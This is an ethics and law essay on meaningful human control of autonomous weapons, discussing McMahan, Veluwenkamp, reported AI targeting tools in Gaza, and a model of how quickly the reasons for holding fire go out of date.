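Walzer holds that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill each other, even if only one side has a just cause. The philosopher Jeff McMahan rejected this in *Killing in War* (2009), the best-known statement of the revisionist view. McMahan argues that a person who is responsible for a wrongful threat loses the right not to be killed, but that merely posing a threat is not enough. A guard who draws a gun on a bank robber does not give the robber a right to shoot him. In the same way, soldiers who defend their country against aggression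 have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, so the invaders are generally not morally permitted to kill them.

Critics reply that most soldiers are young and badly informed, and that many are conscripts. McMahan accepts that ignorance and duress can excuse them, but being excused for fighting is different from being permitted to fight. He also accepts that the law should, at least for now, treat both sides alike, since nearly every army believes its cause is just and no court can decide the question during the war.

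A weapon that responded to McMahan's reason would have to judge its own government's war and, if it found the war unjust, refuse to attack even enemy tanks. No government would buy such a weapon, and nobody should trust software with that judgement. A government could also program the weapon to treat its wars as just, which would make the judgement worthless. The revisionist view also makes liability depend on responsibility rather than on whether someone wears a uniform, so in principle some civilians could be liable. McMahan thinks this is rarely enough to justify killing them, but the possibility shows why a weapon should follow the publicly known distinction between soldiers and civilians instead of judging each person's liability.

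McMahan's view bears on whether leaders may start a war, whether soldiers may serve in it and whether engineers may build weapons for it. Autonomous weapons matter here because an aggressor who uses them has to persuade fewer soldiers to fight.

### What people intend and what they ought to do

So far "reasons" has covered both a commander's plans and the considerations that should restrain her. Philosophers separate the two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) explains. A *normative* reason favours an action, while a *motivating* reason is the one somebody acts on. In Veluwenkamp's (2022) example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

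The distinction applies at every distance from the weapon, from an operator who is mistaken about the vehicle in front of her to a government that is mistaken about the point of the war. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale consists of intentions, plans, goals and norms, most of which are closer to motives. Kozlovski defends this loose usage because designers in different fields need different things from the word "reason", and gives the example of a car that follows its passenger's directions but ignores his wish to cause a traffic jam. The example also shows a drawback of this flexibility, which is that somebody has to decide which wishes should count.

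Veluwenkamp argues that control requires responsiveness to normative reasons. The theory of meaningful human control owes its plausibility to Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility, which only works with normative reasons. A drug addict acts on a strong craving and a true belief that the drug will satisfy it. She would have control if control meant acting on one's motives, but she lacks it because she cannot respond to the good reasons to stop.

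This creates a difficulty for theories on which all reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. A reason to visit someone because she is *my* mother, by contrast, is agent-relative. Classical utilitarianism is the standard example of an agent-neutral theory. If an act would produce the most happiness, the operator, the designer and the minister all have the same reason to bring it about. Defenders of meaningful human control want tracking to help identify who is in control by asking whose reasons the system follows. But if everyone has the same reasons, tracking cannot distinguish one person from another. Veluwenkamp imagines a system that always minimises casualties. The reason it follows is admirable, but if the system kills somebody unjustly, that reason does not identify who should answer for the death.

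He sees three possible responses. Defenders could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but would then disagree with many consequentialists. They could return to motives, which always belong to somebody, but would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility. Or they could assign responsibility by tracing instead of tracking, the option he finds most plausible.

The third option suits weapons best, even if one rejects utilitarianism. The ban on attacking civilians is agent-relative in an important sense, since a commander may not bomb one bus to stop the enemy from bombing two. But her operator, her superiors and the weapon's designers must respect the ban too, so a weapon's attack on civilians does not by itself establish which of them is to blame.

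In an invented case, a commander wants to empty a village of its inhabitants. She orders a weapon to destroy every returning car, and it carries out the order perfectly. The table compares this case with three others.

| Case | Does the weapon follow her intention? | Does it follow the good reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| She orders an attack on an enemy tank, and the weapon attacks | Yes | Yes |
| She orders an attack on villagers' cars, and the weapon attacks | Yes | No |
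| She gives the same order, but a block on civilian cars stops the weapon | No | Yes |
| She honestly mistakes a tractor for a tank, and the weapon attacks it | Yes | No |

If tracking concerns motives, the weapon in the second row is fully under her control, as in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's similar case, and her government could truthfully say so after a massacre. The weapon fails the condition, and so is not under meaningful human control, if tracking concerns normative reasons. This second verdict on the weapon is better, but it might seem to excuse her. The tracing condition rules out that excuse because she knew what the weapon would do. It also distinguishes her from the commander in the fourth row, who may have done nothing blameworthy even though her weapon gets the same two verdicts.

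The first row assumes that her side is entitled to fight. If it is not, and McMahan is right, the second "yes" becomes a "no", and an aggressor's weapon could never be under meaningful human control while it attacked the defenders. Someone who finds that too demanding could limit the relevant reasons to those in humanitarian law, but that would leave the question of whether the war is just to other people.

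The normative reading is also easier to use for judging a weapon than for building one. Veluwenkamp takes normative reasons to be facts, but engineers can program a weapon only with what somebody believes about the facts. The block in the third row contains a judgement that lawmakers and designers made about civilian cars in general, and it protects the villagers only if the software recognises their cars.

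## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

People disagree about whether the software Israel used to find targets in Gaza replaced its users' judgement or carried out their wishes. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with one of the most intense bombing campaigns of the century, and its officers relied on software to find many of the targets.

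The reported systems are all decision-support tools, not autonomous weapons, because officers approved the strikes and aircrews dropped the bombs. Articles of War's *Beyond The Headlines* (2024) therefore treats them as "nonweaponized" AI.

Much of what the public knows about these systems comes from Israeli officers who spoke anonymously. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, drew on seven current and former members of the intelligence services. The two outlets' second investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relied on six intelligence officers. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) and colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped vet, approve or strike targets, and reviewed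 dozens of military records. Noah Sylvia, in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully check such claims unless the military opens its systems.

### The Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The table compares press accounts of three tools with the public explanation by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026.

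| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who uses it | The military's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel (Habsora) | Drone footage, intercepted calls, other surveillance data | Buildings and other objects to attack | A targeting directorate and other intelligence units | Suggests objects for an analyst to research |
| Lavender | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people | A rating from 1 to 100 for how likely a person is to be a militant | Intelligence officers looking for human targets | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
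| "Where's Daddy?" | A list of marked people and data on their location | An alert when one of them enters his home | Targeting officers | None in this explanation |

Nobody disputes that the Gospel exists or that it is fast. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview quoted by +972 that the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". In November 2023 the military itself credited the Gospel with producing targets "at a fast pace". It also claimed that the system reduced civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military later described the system more modestly, saying that an analyst has to examine the basis for each suggestion and an authorised officer has to approve any target. Both descriptions can be true only if the analysts and officers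 checked suggestions as fast as the system produced them.

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad and then looked for them in the rest of the population. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had described a similar machine in a book. His examples of suspicious characteristics included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Four of the sources said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and said that Lavender is not a list of people eligible to attack.

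This denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. Abraham quotes him describing a tool that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and saying that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. But 16 of Kingsley's sources describe Lavender much as the military does, as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. The figure of 37,000 and most of the detail about "Where's Daddy?" depend on anonymous officers' accounts.

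### Twenty seconds for each name

The operator in this case is the intelligence officer who confirmed the target. The pilot, like the one in Ekelhof's example, received a target that others had chosen.

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

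This check could not catch the mistake that B. considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people marked were marked by mistake, and that 20 of those 100 were women. The check would remove the 20 women and leave 80 mistakes among 980 names, so the error rate would fall only from 10 to about 8 percent.

The 90 percent figure also described the list only at the time of the sample. B. said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings, who were weaker matches, so the error rate probably rose. Even an accurate average can hide large differences between the people on a list. A list of 1,000 names would be 90 percent accurate if 800 of them were each 98 percent likely to be militants and the other 200 were each only 58 percent likely. An officer who saw the ratings could check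 those 200 more carefully, but one who received only the names would have no reason to single them out.

The military says that its procedures require an analyst to examine each target independently. It told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled anyone who relied only on Lavender. Kingsley reported that, according to at least eight officers, the amount of checking differed between units. In some units, officers confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In others, three officers said, it was enough that Lavender listed him. The written procedure and the 20-second check may therefore both be real. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two sides' accounts partly consistent, and says the important question is whether anyone analysed a target after the machine's first look.

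### Pressure for more targets

In earlier wars in Gaza, officers worked through a "target bank" of people and places that analysts had already vetted. In 2023 the air force used up much of it within days, according to 11 of Kingsley's sources. Five officers said superiors encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of targets each day. B. recalled commanders shouting for more targets. Another officer told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped.

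By its own count, Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. According to +972, it attacked between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in the 51 days of the 2014 war, or at most about 120 a day.

Commanders wanted to destroy Hamas as a fighting force, and the number of targets became a measure of progress. An officer in the targeting directorate told +972 that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The brigade commander who scores her software by the number of tanks destroyed makes the same mistake, though in Gaza people rather than software were maximising the number. A nearly endless list of targets also removed a reason for restraint, since officers who need weeks to establish one target will probably ask whether it is worth attacking. An officer whom Abraham calls C. said that if one attack fell through, they moved on because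 they had another 36,000 targets.

The time available to check each target depended partly on how soon commanders wanted the attacks. Some of the officers defended the short checks by saying that a war leaves no time to investigate every junior militant. Checking 37,000 names for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. Checking each name for an hour would take 37,000 hours, or about 46 days for 100 analysts working eight hours a day. The analysts had other work, however, and some of the information would have gone stale in that time.

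The military replies that an operational commander, not the officers who identify targets, decides whether to strike each target after considering legal, humanitarian and operational advice about it. The commander can catch a hurried analyst's mistakes only if there is time to review the intelligence and the analyst has recorded more than a name and an address.

### The order of 7 October

The best evidence about the rules of engagement comes from Kingsley, whose team confirmed the military's orders with officers who knew their contents.

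| Date | Reported rule |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars | Many strikes went ahead only if officers expected no civilian harm. The limit was sometimes five civilians and rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may attack even the lowest-ranking militants and risk up to 20 civilians in each strike |
| 8 October | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | The daily limit ends |
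| 5 November | Officers need special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | They need it for nearly all strikes that endanger so many, except those on the most senior commanders |

Abraham's sources differ slightly on how many civilian deaths the army allowed for each junior militant. One remembered a limit of 20 and another a limit of 15. B. said that the limit began at 15, fell to five after a week and then rose again. For a few senior Hamas commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. According to Kingsley, such strikes needed approval from senior generals or sometimes from political leaders.

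By letting mid-ranking officers risk the lives of 20 civilians in a strike, the order of 7 October also ended the high command's review of many attacks, just before their number rose steeply.

If every strike had endangered the full 20 civilians allowed, the army would have reached its daily limit of 500 after 25 strikes. At 430 targets a day, officers could have stayed within that limit only by endangering an average of little more than one civilian per target. Military officials called the limit a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the newspaper that officers might have read it as a quota.

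The military acknowledges that its rules of engagement changed, but says its methods have consistently followed the law. It cites the scale of the Hamas attack, the militants hiding among civilians, and their tunnels. It also says its procedures require commanders to weigh the expected advantage against the civilian harm for each strike, and forbid them to approve strikes by category. But an officer whom Abraham calls A. said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". The order alone can't settle this, since an officer working under a casualty ceiling may still weigh each strike. Sylvia doubts that military lawyers rigorously examined every strike at the pace of the first weeks.

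### What the government wanted

On 7 October Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said publicly that Israel would turn the places where Hamas operated into rubble. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) connects such aims to AI software. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, summarizes that investigation in *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026) and recounts an exchange about 48 hours into the bombing. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When Halevi answered that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly replied that he did not care about targets and wanted the buildings flattened.

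If the report is accurate, a political aim put direct pressure on the process meant to filter it. But that pressure can't explain the order that loosened the rules, because the army had issued the order about two days earlier, within hours of the Hamas attack.

The November 2023 investigation by +972 and Local Call describes another political aim. By the military's figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes tower blocks and public buildings. Choosing a tower block does not require a machine that rates individuals. Three intelligence sources who had worked on strikes on power targets in earlier operations said the purpose was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said all the attacks had a legitimate military target. Both accounts may be correct, since one source said planners could always find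 a floor with some link to Hamas.

There were also political and strategic reasons for restraint. Kingsley links the tighter rules of November 2023 to an international outcry and a need to save ammunition. Abraham's sources mentioned American pressure, and one, E., said the army stopped bombing junior militants mainly to keep bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The army used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023, but fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024.

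### The legal questions

The IDF told the Guardian that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, and that its legal policy on this did not change during the war. This is compatible with Kingsley's findings, because the earlier rules of engagement were stricter than the law as the military understood it, and the order of 7 October removed much of that restraint.

It therefore matters whom the army counted as a member. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers, whom the team had loosely labelled as Hamas operatives. Software trained this way is more likely to mark people who communicate like rescue workers. An officer checking whether a voice is male cannot notice this mistake, because somebody made it months earlier when labelling the data.

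The law requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. One of Abraham's sources said that the army treated mistakes "statistically", so an officer who was unsure about one man could go ahead because the list as a whole was reliable enough. That is difficult to reconcile with a presumption that protects each person separately.

The duty to verify targets also raises questions about timing. One officer told Abraham that the army located a man at home at 8 p.m. and bombed the house at 3 a.m. The man and his family had left by then, and two other families were inside. Kingsley reports a similar strike on a money changer seven hours after officers had last checked his location. It missed him and killed two women. Officers often used phone activity across the whole neighbourhood to estimate how many people were in a building. According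 to two survivors, 52 people were sheltering in a house near Gaza City, where 16 had lived before the war, when a bomb hit it and killed at least 42. The military said it had been aiming at a tunnel.

The army also learned little from such mistakes. Abraham's sources said the army stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior militants. Eleven of Kingsley's sources said it rarely tried to count civilian deaths even when it reviewed a strike. The military told the newspaper that a panel appointed by the chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes.

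Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that four of the military's digital tools, including the three described here, relied on faulty data and could lead to violations of the laws of war. In netzpolitik.org's *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis which concludes that Lavender violates humanitarian law. That analysis is based on press reports and can be no more reliable than they are. In September 2025, a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. The commission's finding concerns the whole campaign and does not establish how analysts used any one tool.

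### Did the software displace judgement?

On one reading, software replaced human judgement. Abraham's sources said officers treated Lavender's results "as if it were a human decision". If so, automation bias and the number of names may have led officers to skip checks they would otherwise have made.

On the other reading, the system did what its commanders wanted. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* quotes Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch, who accepts that the technology is problematic but says people decided how to use it. Sylvia thinks any failures of accuracy or discrimination "must be blamed solely on human choices". B. said he trusted the software's statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

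These readings can both be true because they can apply to people at different distances from the weapon. An order to skip the intelligence file deliberately sets aside the analyst's judgement. The strikes then still depend on what headquarters wants, but no longer on the facts about a particular man. If the military's account is right, analysts and commanders judged every target themselves, and any fault lies in their decisions or their rules.

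One family's experience supports the second reading. In August 2014 Israel attacked the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad. Officers phoned the neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023 a jet bombed a house he was visiting without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, according to his brother. The army had known who he was for at least nine years, so it hardly needed Lavender to identify him. But the rules had clearly changed, and such warnings had been optional since 7 October.

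The fall in munitions use after the rules tightened also suggests that the orders explain the bombing better than the software does. If officers had simply been unable to resist the software, new rules should have made less difference. But the fall may have had other causes, because the air force was running short of guidance kits and most of Gaza's people had fled their homes, which made the lists of addresses less useful. Officers in different units also checked their targets very differently despite having access to the same tools, which is further evidence that the orders mattered.

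The dates leave some doubt about how much of the bombing resulted from Lavender. E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while other sources said the army approved wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. If both are right, much of that bombing came before the approval. But other officers described the bombing and the approved use of the lists as overlapping.

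The military's own records could settle more than interviews can. For each strike, they might show whether the name came from Lavender, how long an officer spent on it, what material he opened and how often he rejected a name. If some officers had an hour for each name and orders to examine the intelligence, and still approved nearly every mistake, that would be strong evidence that the software had displaced their judgement. If they caught most of the mistakes, the fault would lie with whoever told the other officers to take 20 seconds. Records of what senior commanders knew could also show whether the practice had escaped their control. It had if they believed that analysts were verifying every name, as the written procedure requires, but not if they had seen the results of the sample and accepted an error rate of 10 percent.

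The public evidence fits the second reading better, at least for the scale of the killing. But the software also contributed, because it made the order practicable. B. said that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior militants and did not know who they were. Officers who could identify only a few dozen targets by hand could have made little use of permission to bomb tens of thousands of junior militants at home. A critic quoted in Washington Post reporting, which the NZ Herald republished, likewise blames the higher death toll on a looser casualty limit combined with the software's speed and questionable accuracy. The military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage.

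### If a weapon had applied the list

The war in Gaza provides evidence about human approval of strikes, but no direct evidence of how a weapon behaves when it selects its own targets, because people approved the strikes. B.'s 20-second review would satisfy a rule that a person must sign off on every strike. If an autonomous weapon had attacked the same targets without his review, only women whom Lavender had marked by mistake would have lost any protection.

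Removing the officer would have lost much more in the units where officers listened for a man's own words about his role in Hamas. The loss from automating an approval therefore depends on what the person was checking, and it can't be measured by counting the people involved.

With a suitable sensor, an autonomous weapon might have improved one part of the process by looking for the man at 3 a.m. instead of relying on where he had been at 8 p.m. But to spare the families in the house, it would also have had to detect people behind walls and hold fire when the results were uncertain.

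Lavender also differs from the target profiles that most autonomous weapons use. It rates people by their contacts, phones and addresses, which no sensor above a house can observe, so a weapon would have to rely on Lavender's ratings to identify militants. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover a drone that searched for and attacked people on a list of those ratings, but not Lavender itself, which applies no force.

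Several officers who carried out this policy later described it to journalists, and one said that a mistaken strike on two families had made him want to speak. A drone working through the same list would have left only its logs, which the military could have kept secret.

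## Where in the targeting cycle control must hold

In Gaza a person approved every strike, but some officers approved a name in 20 seconds without looking at the evidence. So a human decision before the attack is not enough. It also matters when the person decides and what she knows at that moment, and writers on autonomous weapons disagree about both.

### Control through planning

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that no rule of humanitarian law requires a weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians or judge proportionality. The law requires attacks to have lawful effects, which a force can achieve through how it uses a weapon as well as through the weapon's own abilities. NATO's six targeting phases give people many chances to set limits before launching a weapon.

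These decisions lead up to what Roorda calls the moment of "no return", after which people can no longer influence the violence directly. If a crew can reprogramme a cruise missile in flight, the moment comes when reprogramming stops being feasible. If a platform searches an area for enemy tanks and fires at those it recognises, the moment comes when somebody launches the platform, possibly hours before it fires. The person who makes this decision needs to know at least five things:

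1. the situation at the time
2. how the weapon will work and what effects it will have
3. how the situation might change before those effects occur
4. how accurate the intelligence is
5. what the law and her orders require

If the commander isn't convinced that the attack will stay within those requirements, she has to cancel it or keep planning. She could choose more specific targets, shrink the area, shorten the mission or set up a perimeter to keep the situation from changing. Roorda also notes that although a more sophisticated weapon can handle more complex missions, commanders may restrict it more tightly because they understand it less.

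Heather Roff developed the idea of meaningful human control with Richard Moyes of Article 36, who coined the phrase. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Roff insists that it always meant processes and rules that people set up before, during and after a war, not physical control over the weapon. Nobody has physical control over a sling stone or a nuclear missile after launch. Requiring a human to pull the trigger for every shot could also lead a force to choose an unguided mortar over a more accurate weapon, a choice Roff considers inhumane.

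Roff's argument shows that control can include planning, but not that planning is sufficient for control. Commanders may delegate some tasks but not others. Roff says the whole dispute depends on which ones, but does not try to settle it there.

Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) goes further and defends weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. Wood calls a system "will-extending" if its user knows it well enough to predict roughly what it will do and limit it accordingly. The example is again the anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks. In Wood's view, a soldier who launches it at night, when few civilians will be working, is in control even if it hits a bulldozer, because she knew of the risk and accepted it, as she would if she threw a grenade into a building.

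Wood also attacks the tracking condition directly, with the example of an office thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels. One day she wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, even though a visiting colleague has a medical condition that may make him or her ill in the cold. The thermostat can't respond to this reason for keeping the room warm. Wood concludes that the owner had control all along but failed in her duty to her colleague.

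The example is less damaging than it looks. In one version, the owner can change the setting only early in the morning. If the colleague calls at noon to say he is coming, the room will still be cold, even though she hasn't forgotten anything. She controlled the temperature in the morning but can no longer act on her new reason to change it. The tracking condition identifies this loss of control, which is much more serious when the machine is a weapon.

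Wood accepts that attackers will probably need more extensive precautions as the time between release and impact grows, but doesn't say how much more extensive.

### A decision close to each attack

Asaro's view that a human must judge the legitimacy of lethal force in each case leads to a stricter answer. The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell likewise argues that people must make lethal decisions in "near time", shortly before force is used. Human Rights Watch, quoted by Wood, wants human control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". The best practical argument for this position is that someone who decides late can take account of recent events and cancel an attack that has become unlawful.

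Wood replies that crews often have no time to approve each interception, so the rule would forbid missile defences that armed forces have used for decades without much objection. It might even forbid a shell that scatters several warheads, if each warhead counts as a separate attack.

Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects that requiring a human action for every attack gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. She imagines a Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area in 15 seconds, and prompts the operator to approve a strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires, with one second left, and kills six non-combatants. Trabucco argues that people who ask only whether the operator had control overlook the designers and the planner who authorised strikes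 in remote areas.

That is a fair point about responsibility, but the story doesn't count against requiring a decision close to the attack, because the drone fired without one. Somebody had designed or set it to fire if it got no answer. If it had held fire instead, the six people would have lived, though the vehicle might have escaped.

However, the person who makes a late decision may know less than the planners, as Ekelhof's pilot did. Deciding late helps only if it brings in facts the planners lacked.

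### Control that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini reject any single rule for all weapons. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, they give human control three purposes: to keep a weapon's errors from harming civilians, to ensure that somebody can be held criminally responsible, and to leave life-and-death decisions to moral agents. They then use a five-level scale, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, to ask how much control a given use requires. The table draws on both that article and the version of the scale in their earlier *Filling the Empty Box*.

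| Level | Who does what | When they would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Always |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | For targets chosen during planning, or for attacks on people where no civilians are present |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | For defences against incoming shells and missiles |
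| L5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Not at all, unless the limits on space and time are extremely tight |

L1 and L2 are the default. States would have to agree on every exception, taking into account the mission, its location and how the weapon works. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is a reason for stricter control.

Their main example against relying on planning is the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. During that time the enemy may drive a mobile radar from empty country to a site near a school or hospital. The commander's limits on area and time would still apply, but they would not protect the civilians there.

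Amoroso and Tamburrini also discuss the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside an area set by its user. They treat it as a borderline case and would not grant it an exception. An early version could only find targets this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let people pick targets with a laser.

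A strict default makes sense while nobody knows how a new weapon will behave. But the levels describe who does what, not when, so a person at L3 might approve a target an hour before the weapon reaches it. The exception at L5 depends on how tight the limits on space and time are, but Amoroso and Tamburrini offer no way to measure this. Their scheme also relies on states agreeing to a list of exceptions, which may be difficult, since those states could not agree on the word "negotiate" in November 2026.

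### Planning and design together

*Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) combines Ekelhof's account of planning with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory. Planners decide where and why to use a weapon, and designers determine whether it will respond to the planners' intentions once deployed. If the two groups work separately, planners may choose a weapon they don't understand, and designers don't know which intentions it has to respond to. Umbrello would therefore put targeting specialists on the design teams.

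If both halves are in place, Umbrello considers even full autonomy unproblematic, because no weapon or soldier acts outside a plan. If a weapon stays inside its permitted area but kills far more civilians than the planners accepted, investigators can ask whether its designers made it as responsive as possible to what the planners wanted.

In Trabucco's drone example, the planner allowed strikes in remote areas, presumably expecting the operator to decide, but the drone's design removed that protection. Coupling planning and design would probably have exposed the mistake. But planners and designers can't account for facts that appear only after they have both finished their work.

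Umbrello concedes that ground weapons will often meet changing situations inside their planned area, and that planning may then not be enough. Umbrello hopes that better design can help and suggests that any ban should distinguish ground, air and naval weapons. But those categories fit the problem badly. The Harpy is an air weapon, yet its targets can drive away. A ground robot watching a sealed minefield may meet less change in a month than an aircraft over a city meets in an hour.

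### A test for each reason

Much of this disagreement depends on how much can change between a decision and its effect, which none of these writers measures. The following test is an original proposal and does not come from any of them. For each reason that bears on an attack, it asks:

- How fast do the facts behind this reason change?
- How long ago did a person last set it?
- Can the weapon sense a change, or can somebody who learns of it recall the weapon?

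If the facts change slowly, people can make the decision during planning. If the facts change fast and the change would go undetected, someone has to check them again shortly before the strike. If nobody can, the commander should change the mission or not launch the weapon.

Consider a munition that hunts radars for four hours without a communications link. One reason to hold fire would be that the enemy has moved the radar beside a clinic. Suppose the chance of this is constant, at a rate of *r* per hour. The probability that the planners' judgement is out of date after *t* hours is then

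P = 1 − e^(−rt)

At r = 0.05, an average of one such move every 20 hours, P is about 18 percent after four hours. If a person had checked the surroundings 20 seconds before impact, P would be about 0.03 percent, roughly 650 times smaller.

The formula also works in reverse. If a commander will accept a probability *p* of acting on an outdated reason, the longest she can leave it unchecked is

t = −ln(1 − p) ÷ r

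For p = 1 percent and r = 0.05, that is 12 minutes. The next table applies both formulas to the other layers. All the rates are invented, though the rules of engagement rate roughly matches the earlier assumption of one change every ten days.

| Layer | A change that would be a reason to hold fire | Rate per hour | Out of date after 4 hours | Longest gap for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's decision | Her own side captures the radar | 0.01 | 3.9% | 1 hour |
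| Commander's intent | She cancels the air raid that the radar threatened | 0.02 | 7.7% | 30 minutes |
| Rules of engagement | Headquarters closes the area to attacks | 0.004 | 1.6% | 2.5 hours |
| Political aims | The government agrees to a ceasefire | 0.0004 | 0.2% | 25 hours |
| Humanitarian law: proportionality | The crew moves the radar beside a clinic | 0.05 | 18% | 12 minutes |
| Humanitarian law: surrender | The crew surrenders and leaves the radar on | 0.002 | 0.8% | 5 hours |
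| Moral reasons beyond the law | The crew is about to desert | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

This order is quite different from the one on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale. Humanitarian law is among the most distant reasons and takes decades to change, but the facts it applies to can change within minutes. A reason's distance from the weapon is therefore a poor guide to how early people can settle it. On these figures, a government can decide before a four-hour flight whether it wants a ceasefire, but somebody has to check for the clinic during execution, just before the strike.

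Reading the rows separately also understates the problem, because a change in any one reason is enough to make the attack a mistake. The known rates add up to 0.0864 per hour, so the chance that at least one reason is out of date after four hours is 29 percent. To keep that chance at 1 percent, people would have to recheck every reason roughly every seven minutes.

The munition itself would sense almost none of these changes, because the radar's signal would stay the same. If designers added a camera and software that detected nine in ten moves to a clinic, the chance of missing such a move within four hours would fall from 18 to about 2 percent. A link would help with the ceasefire and the cancelled raid, because headquarters would know about both. It would help with the clinic only if somebody could see the radar.

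Without a link or a better sensor, a commander can still choose a different mission. If the radar stands on an uninhabited island and can't be moved, civilians might arrive nearby at a rate of 0.0005 per hour, and the risk after four hours would be 0.2 percent. Most of the precautions on Roorda's list either lower the rate of change, as a perimeter or a fixed target does, or shorten the mission.

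The model has serious limits. Changes in war don't arrive at a constant rate. Schools fill at eight in the morning, and a radar crew that has just learned of a munition overhead is much more likely to move. An enemy who knew how often people checked could wait until just after a check to act. Changes also tend to happen together. For example, a ceasefire might cancel the air raid and close the area on the same afternoon.

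The formula also assumes that the planners were initially right. If there was a 10 percent chance that they had misjudged the surroundings, the chance of error after four hours would be 26 percent instead of 18. The model also gives all mistakes equal weight, although a wasted munition matters less than a destroyed clinic. Someone with authority has to choose the acceptable risk, and might reasonably demand far less than 1 percent where many people could die.

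The test has nothing to offer on dignity, since that objection would remain even if the weapon made no errors.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the dead at 175 or more, most of them children, though other counts are lower. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that four months later the list of the dead was still incomplete.

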